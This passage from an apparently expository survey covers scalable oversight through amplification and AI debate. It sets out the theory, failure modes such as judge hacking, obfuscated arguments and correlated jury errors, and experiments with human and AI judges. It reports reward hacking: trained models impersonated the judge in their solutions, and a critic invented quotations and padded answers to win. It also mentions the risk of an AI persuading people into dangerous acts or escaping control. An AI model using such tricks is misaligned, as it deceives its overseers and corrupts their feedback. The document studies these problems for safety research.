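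Christiano admits that a harmless-looking decomposition can produce such steps. For example, H might ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" If the first answer is slightly wrong, the best behavior according to that answer may include stopping the user from correcting it. He recommends asking instead what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which allows for the guess being wrong. H therefore needs to understand this danger as well as the task. Training X to imitate H doesn't remove the danger, because X would learn the bad decomposition from H.

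The two also disagreed about training for reward. Dai argued that if the overseer's evaluations had a security hole, reinforcement learning with enough computing power would find it. He thought it safer to let the overseer direct any search for good actions, because an overseer who knows the situation can decide how many options to consider and avoid options likely to exploit a flaw. Christiano suggested keeping the trained policy close to one that imitates. But he expected to need secure evaluations anyway, because a competitive AI would have to search for highly rated actions both during training and in use.

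Christiano later added a note to his 2016 post on security amplification. He still considered the basic approach plausible, but it had become clear to him that meta-execution could not work on its own.

Much of the disagreement can be tested by experiment, since people can play the part of the copies. Christiano spent part of a summer trying meta-execution himself and became more optimistic about its security, but he was unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. Saunders mentions experiments at Ought, without the strict limit on message size, on whether people can solve difficult problems by dividing them up.

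To test whether reviewers are harder to mislead when they see only fragments of a trial report, researchers could give some reviewers complete reports and others fragments, then count how many misleading reports each group approves. They would also have to count how many sound reports each group rejects, because seeing only fragments may also make good work harder to recognize.

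## Debate in theory: an opponent is meant to cancel persuasion

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Amplification tries to protect people by controlling what they read, while debate lets the judge read an AI's best case for an answer and relies on a second AI to expose what is wrong with it. The person in amplification has to think of the subquestion that would reveal an error, whereas in debate an opponent rewarded for finding the error chooses where to look.

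### The rules of the game

The two AI systems, which the paper calls Alice and Bob, each begin by stating an answer, and both may give the same one. They then make a limited number of short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, users need only the opening answer, because training should have favored answers that survive a debate.

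In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind at each step, so the debate continues, even if the judge feels sure, until one side has no further statement that it expects to change the judge's mind.

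This exchange leaves out nearly everything one could say about the two places. The possible arguments form a huge tree in which each statement branches into possible replies, and a debate follows one path through it. If both sides always choose their strongest reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

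### Persuasion on both sides

Debate does not assume that the judge's decision is causally independent of the AI, because training rewards both systems for convincing the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call this a fundamental tension in the method. Irving and colleagues hope that the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They point out that neither debater has to lie. Each debater chooses its own answer, unlike a lawyer, who has to defend the client.

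We can adapt the earlier formula for a rater who likes a confident tone. If r is how strong an answer looks on the evidence and δ is what its presentation adds, then

P(judge picks Alice) = σ([r(Alice) + δ(Alice)] − [r(Bob) + δ(Bob)])

Suppose the true answer is half a point ahead on the evidence and a confident tone adds one point. If only the liar sounds confident, the liar wins 62% of the time. If both sound confident, or if the honest side persuades the judge to ignore tone, the honest side wins 62% of the time. Debate can therefore work with a judge who is open to persuasion, but it assumes that the liar's advantage in presentation is smaller than the truth's advantage on the evidence.

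One reason to expect an opponent to cancel persuasion is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. In their illustration, the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another lie. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play. Whether truth also has an advantage in ordinary conversation is a separate empirical question.

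### What honesty needs in order to win

The argument for debate has four premises:

1. The two debaters are about equally strong.
2. A wrong answer has a flaw that the opponent can find and point out.
3. The judge recognizes the flaw once the opponent has pointed it out.
4. Training comes close enough to optimal play that debaters find and use such flaws.

Equal strength matters because a much stronger liar could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. It is also the easiest premise to satisfy, since one model can play both sides. Speaking order may still give one side an advantage, so Irving and colleagues suggest having both speak at once, running each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side bonus points, as Go does for the player who moves second. But two copies of a model may share blind spots, as an agent and its assistant may in recursive reward modeling. If neither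 copy notices an error in the survival analysis, neither will raise it, even in a fair debate. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would reveal an intentional lie but not a mistake that both make.

A debate can be short only if refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. The judge may find this rule unnatural and keep believing an answer because another point was more moving. The rule also works poorly when an answer rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfident claims. But even a well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about some points by chance, and an opponent can search for those.

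The paper imagines a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that a lemma on page 1729 is the first mistake, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one logical step full of unfamiliar terms. A judge might be able to check the logic without knowing the terms, but the paper leaves it to experiments to show whether people can do this reliably. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an argument by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. In the failed debates examined in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the losing side had often identified the flaw correctly but the AI judge did not use the information, so finding the flaw may not be the hard part.

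The theory describes optimal play, which no real system will reach. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the optimum will sometimes miss arguments but will not mislead on purpose, though they say their argument for this is far from solid. Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters could become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a version that starts lying. Keeping older versions as opponents sometimes prevents this.

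### Counting primes with a judge who can only add

In the paper's formal result, a program called H replaces the human. It reads a question and the debaters' statements and returns "true" or "false" in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

If H works alone, it can answer the questions in the class P, those that a program can solve in polynomial time. If one AI proposes a solution and H checks it, the method reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning from human judgment. With one reply from an opponent, the condition for Alice to win is

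∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. Alice wins if there is some x that H accepts no matter what Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would take exponentially long. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

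The paper illustrates this with a debate over how many prime numbers there are up to 1,024. There are 172, of which 97 are in the lower half of the range. Suppose Alice claims 173. She also has to say how many are in the lower half. If she correctly says 97, her total implies 76 in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to divide that half, and Bob again picks the part with the wrong count. After ten divisions, only one number is left, and Alice has made a false claim about it. H only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. For numbers with up to 100 binary digits, counting every prime would be infeasible, but the debate would need only about 100 divisions. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

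Irving and colleagues call such results analogies, since no real AI has unlimited computing power. The theorem also doesn't address influence on the judge. The designer can choose H to suit the problem, so that the side that is right always wins, but nobody can choose a human judge's rule in this way. H also gives the same verdict on the same statements, however many debates it has already judged.

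*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) kept the fixed judge but dropped the need for an honest debater with unlimited computation. It proves results for debates in which the honest side does only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with no limit. The number of human judgments stays constant as the task grows, so a person checking a long legal contract, for example, might read only a fixed number of sentences.

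Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. In one version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. In another, each answer is an independent random draw, so asking repeatedly averages out the noise. The debaters can predict the oracle's answers but cannot change how it answers. A result counts as correct if it matches what very extensive human review would conclude, so if people would still overrate confident reports after such review, the theorem does not guarantee that debate corrects the error.

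### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The 2018 paper's one experiment also used a fixed judge. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters could see the image, but the judge, a small neural network, could not. Each debater named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

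Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels. From six such pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

The liar had ample opportunity to exploit the judge. Both debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before every move. The researchers also tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted the one that worked best for the liar. The result depended on making the liar name a digit at the start. Without that requirement, the liar could change its lie during the game and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The honest debater's win rate with six pixels then fell to 74.4%.

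When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were fairly scattered, but in debates the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. The researchers think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with some ink. To prove that a digit is not an 8, an honest debater would need to show an empty spot where an 8 has ink, and the rules did not allow it. Debate removed many of the judge's random mistakes but left those the opponent could not correct.

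The judge could not get tired and had no opinion about the answer before the game. The researchers kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the truth during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

### Beliefs, manipulation and convincing machines

Irving and colleagues discuss several ways in which a human judge could be worse than H. One is *belief bias*, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's existing beliefs instead of its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, Bob may not be able to overturn it in a single line of argument, especially if his reply uses premises that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't. The paper suggests a majority vote among several judges, more weight for better judges, different instructions, and training. It may also be enough to know which questions people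 cannot judge well.

The debaters will probably also learn to influence the judge's bias. This favors the true answer only if reducing the bias is easier than increasing it.

A capable AI might also use text to persuade a person to do something dangerous. Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so they would keep statements short. An attempt would then take several turns, and Bob could win by exposing it. Developers might also notice early attempts, for example if one debater suddenly won every time it spoke first. Irving and colleagues admit that noticing would not help if the first success let the AI escape human control.

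The defense assumes that Bob can recognize the weakness and explain it before it misleads the judge. Keeping statements short also has a drawback, as in Christiano's proposal for amplification. An answer that needs a long explanation, such as a good software design, may lose to one that is simpler to defend.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never called out the tricks. This shows that persuasion can affect a judge who hears both sides, but the experiment did not test whether exposing the tricks would counter them.

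Irving and colleagues also discuss why training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. Developers can't simply reward both debaters when both are honest, because they have no definition of honesty that they can turn into a reward. The game would also no longer be zero-sum, so the debaters could get more reward by agreeing on a consistent lie. Irving and colleagues add that the danger is not specific to debate, because ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach an agent to fool its reward function.

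### A biased person changes the best strategy

Even when an opponent can answer back, a person's bias can change the best strategy for both debaters. Suppose an AI advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. This player dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock instead one time in three. To even out the player's moves, the AI has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The person then plays well, but the AI's advice no longer describes good play. This matters in debate because the developer keeps the AI's stated answer.

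A similar calculation applies to debate. Let p be the chance that the judge picks the truth when one debater defends it and the other defends a particular falsehood. If both give the same answer, each wins half the time.

| A debater's chance of winning | Opponent says the truth | Opponent says the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| It says the truth | 50% | p |
| It says the falsehood | 1 − p | 50% |

If p is 55%, the truth is the better choice whatever the opponent does, but if p is 45%, the falsehood is better. A small change in the judge can therefore reverse the best strategy. Once both debaters open with the falsehood, neither has a reason to object to it.

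This can happen even when the judge is accurate on average. A judge who picks the truth 95% of the time on nine topics and 45% of the time on a tenth averages 90%. Debaters that can tell the topics apart will still do best by giving false answers on the tenth.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge is unbiased. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion about the drug with 100 claims about small groups of patients, all of which must be true for her argument to work. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, so at least one claim must be false, but he can't work out which. If he attacks one at random, he will probably pick a true one and lose. This is an *obfuscated argument*, meaning one with a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation.

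Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that such arguments appeared unplanned in earlier experiments by Barnes. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), they propose different roles for the two sides. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice can then challenge one of his probabilities as too high or too low.

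Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because he can give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If their errors were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be only about 37%, so the conclusion would not look well supported. If Alice does not know which claim is false, she cannot reliably show that a particular estimate is too high or too low.

The method assumes stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. The example with 100 claims is not stable, because if Bob raised each estimate from 99% to 99.9%, the chance that all the claims are true would rise from 37% to 90%. Long arguments in which every step has to hold are therefore hard to judge even with the new protocol.

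### The "good human input" premise

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, outlines a debate-based safety case for an AI that does AI research inside a company. The sketch requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, evidence that the debaters do not avoid well-rewarded strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, and "good human input".

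UK AISI defines this premise as the assumption that human inputs, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people are asked in debates. Random errors should average out over training, so the concern is systematic error, for instance from claims that play on people's biases or emotions. Under this premise, people's systematic errors about reality must stay below some limit, and so must the errors of any model that imitates their judgments.

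This allows some influence on the judge but requires its harmful effect to be small, and how small is an open problem. UK AISI excludes questions that involve value judgments because it expects less systematic bias in technical research, though it still expects cognitive biases and reasoning mistakes. It does not think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way for debate to tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the human answers on any set of questions up to that share. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would still hold with human errors on any such set.

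It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring a reviewer's error rate. A reviewer might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer half of their debates to that 1%. A low error rate on an ordinary test would then be weak evidence that the verdicts used in training are correct.

In the comments, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answer. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could check some answers, and that otherwise developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly. The second method sets ε by what the AI can still do and gives no evidence about how often people are wrong.

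### Systematic errors and juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study systematic judge errors in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the result as showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In the abstract of a talk titled *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris explains that debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. The proposed partial remedy, "debate-by-jury", works when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

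The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If five jurors each have an independent chance p of being right, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five correct votes.

| Five jurors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each is right 60% of the time, independently | 68% |
| Each is right 60% of the time, but one argument sways them all alike | 60% |
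| A shared bias lowers each to 40%, with votes otherwise independent | 32% |

When one argument sways all five jurors in the same way, they always vote together, so the jury is no better than one juror. A jury can also amplify a bias. In the last row, each juror is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Adding jurors makes this worse. If each juror were right 40% of the time, a jury of 101 would be right only about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% if each were right 60% of the time.

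AI jurors often share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The errors of the most accurate frontier models had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models came from different companies. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, ten judges with that correlation give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Of the combinations tested, mixing frontier models with open-weight ones worked best. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

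Human jurors may make more varied errors, but those errors would not automatically stay independent. If a majority of five jurors decides the debate, a debater gains nothing by misleading only one of them but wins by misleading three. Training against a jury therefore rewards debaters for finding weaknesses that most jurors share.

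## Debate in experiments: human and AI judges

The theory of debate leaves it to experiments to show how often a judge picks the truth when both sides argue well, and whether judges stay accurate once training rewards the debaters for winning. Most studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In most designs, that answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where nobody argues against the AI.

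### Stories the judge could not read

Early experiments made the debaters more expert than the judge by letting only the debaters read a story of several thousand words. The judge had to answer a question about it from their arguments and quotations. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hired members of New York University's debate team and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got the same result with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Julian Michael cautions in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that their AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy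 easy to beat. Hiding the story also helps debate because an opponent can show the judge the decisive sentence, which has little to do with exposing bad reasoning. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried tasks without hidden text in 2024, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

### Correction and persuasion

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have already known it before the debate. To rule this out, Carro and colleagues recorded what people believed before and after the arguments. They chose ten scientific and technological topics involving facts that few people know, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

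Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement about the topic, such as whether humans have built supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of participants who chose correctly and incorrectly. The participant then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of argument and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, who had to defend the statements assigned to them. After exclusions, the study had 507 judgments, each from a different person, across five conditions.

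Converted from percentages into people, the two main conditions came out like this:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The two methods differ in ways that the final answers alone don't show. The consultant changed 34 out of 80 minds, compared with 23 out of 92 in debate, but moved people away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. In debate, about five out of six changes were towards the truth. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, although it did not improve accuracy.

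Chance could explain some of the corrections. The debate group began with more wrong answers than right ones, so people who guessed again would tend to improve. But random guessing would have produced only 13 or 14 corrections among the 23 changes, and there were 19.

### What 92 judges can show

If debate moved people towards and away from the truth equally often, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur in about 0.3% of experiments. Carro and colleagues adjusted for the many tests they ran, which raised the p-value for debate to 0.028, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

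A significant gain in one condition and no significant change in the other do not prove that debate is better than consultancy. The counts in the table give a difference in final accuracy of 9 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −6 to 24. The changes in accuracy differ by 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests. The evidence favors debate, but its advantage could be anywhere from very small to very large.

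The results from the smaller groups are less conclusive. People who started with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, which was still below chance, and the change was not significant on its own. In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one fact and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 67%. We would expect this if debate had corrected their understanding of the whole topic, but they might also have been guessing.

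### Votes and discussions

Since a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes, Carro and colleagues also looked at groups. They afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, without asking anyone to vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave confident people more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains had a p-value of 0.028.

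Most of this improvement came from the debate, not the vote. In a pooled sample of individual judges, about 61% were right after reading a debate, while a majority vote was right in 62.5% of 72 groups. If three judges were each right 61% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 66% of the time. The actual figure may be lower because the same debate misled several judges in the same way, but 72 groups are too few to distinguish 62.5% from 66%. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more groups than simple voting did.

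Discussion did not help either. When people talked in groups after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A company that has its reviewers discuss each debate might therefore get more confident but no more accurate verdicts.

### Judges with strong opinions

People know little about exascale computers and may not mind changing their view of them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who judged scientific claims over 448 debate and 448 consultancy sessions. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

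Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with a consultant. Skeptics became more accurate with both methods, and the 4.7-point advantage of debate over consultancy in this group was not significant. The published version adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points.

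In the consultancy sessions, a single AI often changed the judge's mind. When it argued for the truth, 75% of the judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer, and when it argued for a falsehood, 51% of those who had started out right switched to the wrong one. The truth was more persuasive, but consultancy was still not useful, because it misled about 71 judges and corrected about 62. This happened because more of the judges who disagreed with the consultant had started out right (140) than wrong (83).

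Each judge took part in several sessions, so the 896 sessions carry less information than sessions with 896 separate people would. Carro and colleagues avoided this by using each person once. The two studies used different subjects and different models, but both found that people benefited from hearing an opposing debater but not from hearing a single advocate. The debaters in both studies had not been trained against the people who judged them.

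### AI judges that check and AI judges that summarize

With AI judges, Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Many of the models could already answer the questions, so there were fewer errors to correct. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy for three other commercial models changed by about three percentage points or less.

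The researchers also gave AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These tests may partly measure obedience, because the instructions asked the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough.

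Panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to give way if it was right:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

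The contrast between uniform and mixed panels is statistically clear only with seven judges. With three copies, the difference between correct and wrong minorities was not significant once the researchers adjusted for confidence. The mixed panels also combined different models with different demographic personas, so we can't tell which helped. Still, forcing three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%, so discussion among copies can discard correct answers that a judge already had.

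*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one explanation for why some AI judges gain from debate and others do not. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Nothing was hidden from the judge. The researchers gave right and wrong solutions equal weight when scoring the judges, so a judge that approved everything could not score well.

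Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and had no effect on the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate helped mainly by leading judges to approve fewer wrong solutions. On the programming problems, using two consultants instead of one did not have the same effect, so the gain did not come simply from having more text to read.

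In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence made the judge check less. After consultancy, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the cases where its verdict was correct. With a critic in the transcript, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarized what the two sides had said instead. An opponent can therefore affect a verdict in a way the designer did not intend, by using up or replacing the judge's own attention.

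Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers describe the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Results from human judges do not fit this account neatly, since the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues benefited from debate although they knew little about the topics.

### Training debaters against an AI judge

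A single debate can show whether a judge can be misled, but finding out whether debaters learn to mislead judges requires training them. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described an early attempt to train debaters, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained a model by having it debate itself. The accuracy of an AI judge rose by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. Debaters in both projects had to defend an assigned answer, so neither project could test whether training makes a model choose true answers.

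Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model called Alice solved competition mathematics problems, and a smaller model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the same model that played Alice also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was split accordingly. If six favored Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

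To follow the judge, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the truth at each stage:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. A value of 1 means the verdicts always match the truth, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

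Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The correlation also fell, although the judge was the same model with the same instructions throughout. Its error rate depended on what Alice had learned to write, as in the earlier example of two policies and one reviewer. Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single model learned to fool the judge in every set-up they tried.

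With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy rose to 74.7% and remained near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The peak gain is only about two points. The lasting accuracy matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

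The comparison warrants some caution. It rests on three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the true answers. The researchers also made the debate model learn in steps a quarter of the usual size to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. She may have taken longer to find tricks partly because she was learning everything more slowly, but that would not easily explain why her peak was higher.

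Other remedies did worse. Alice learned to fool the judge faster when it compared two solutions side by side, and a critic that did not train along with her was no better than no critic. The critic result differs from other work cited by Kenton and colleagues, in which optimizing the critic added little.

Another experiment suggests why tricks spread so easily. With only a fifth of the training problems, a model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, and the gap in reward was smaller for a model trained to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each kind of mathematics problem needs its own skills. If so, a model could learn to persuade from the few questions where persuasion works, then do it on all the others.

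### The limit on the critic's words

Bob, the opponent that kept Alice honest, also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored long answers. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers got their main result only after limiting Bob's visible critique to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

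The limit did not make Bob honest. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, because he earned reward only when Alice lost. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare his role to a defense attorney's. They accept that he may lie, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, but they don't think his tactics inspire confidence.

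In this experiment, having an opponent was not enough protection, and debate also needed a rule from outside the game to stop the opponent from becoming a new source of influence. Irving and colleagues had also wanted short statements, so the need for a limit is consistent with the original proposal. But the result depends on choosing the limit well, and the researchers could see Alice's accuracy collapse only because they had the true answers. Without those answers, a developer would still notice a critic who won almost every time, but might miss one who won unfairly only occasionally.

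The 150-word limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error in a survival analysis.

Alice was at a disadvantage in the main experiment because she could not answer Bob. Kenton and colleagues also tried letting her reply when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more accurate, and her answers became nearly as good as with the stronger judge, but she too used capital letters and accusations in her replies. With the stronger judge, letting her reply made no difference.

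Rebuttals had also rarely affected verdicts in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, where verdicts with and without them agreed 94–99% of the time. Those researchers did not train the debaters, however, and rebuttals that rarely change a verdict could still matter in training if they make false accusations less rewarding.

Even a critic with good intentions might struggle to get the judge to accept the truth. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Bob, the critic, learned to tell whether a solution was right, and did it well, when he was rewarded only for that, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. The theory of debate assumes that a judge will recognize a flaw once somebody points it out, and this judge often may not have done so.

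### Trained debaters have not faced human judges

Nobody appears to have published a study in which debaters trained at length against human judges. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about work in progress, describes a design for one, in which the debaters would learn directly from what convinces people. A person reads a debate and states how confident they are in each side. If they are 75% confident in answer A, the debater arguing for A earns a small reward and the other debater gets a small penalty.

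One obstacle to using human judges is the time they need. Sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each, so 10,000 verdicts would take more than 1,800 hours. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to provide the reward in future training, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Julian Michael expects debate to need many human judges, with investment on the scale of current training from human feedback. A reward model trained on human verdicts would be cheaper than human judges, but the debaters could exploit its mistakes.

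In the existing experiments, therefore, people judged debaters that had not trained against them, and trained debaters faced AI judges. We can't combine these results by assuming people would resist what fooled a small language model. Most people would probably see through a solution containing the claim that the judge was already convinced, but training a critic against people would remove that trick and reinforce whatever worked on them.

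The experiments also gave the judges' standards little chance to change. Kenton and colleagues kept their AI judge fixed throughout training. People in Carro and colleagues' study judged only once, and those in Rahman and colleagues' study averaged about nine debates each. A drug-trial reviewer would read hundreds of debates, and the debaters would keep learning from the reviewer's verdicts.

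## How far AI can change people's beliefs

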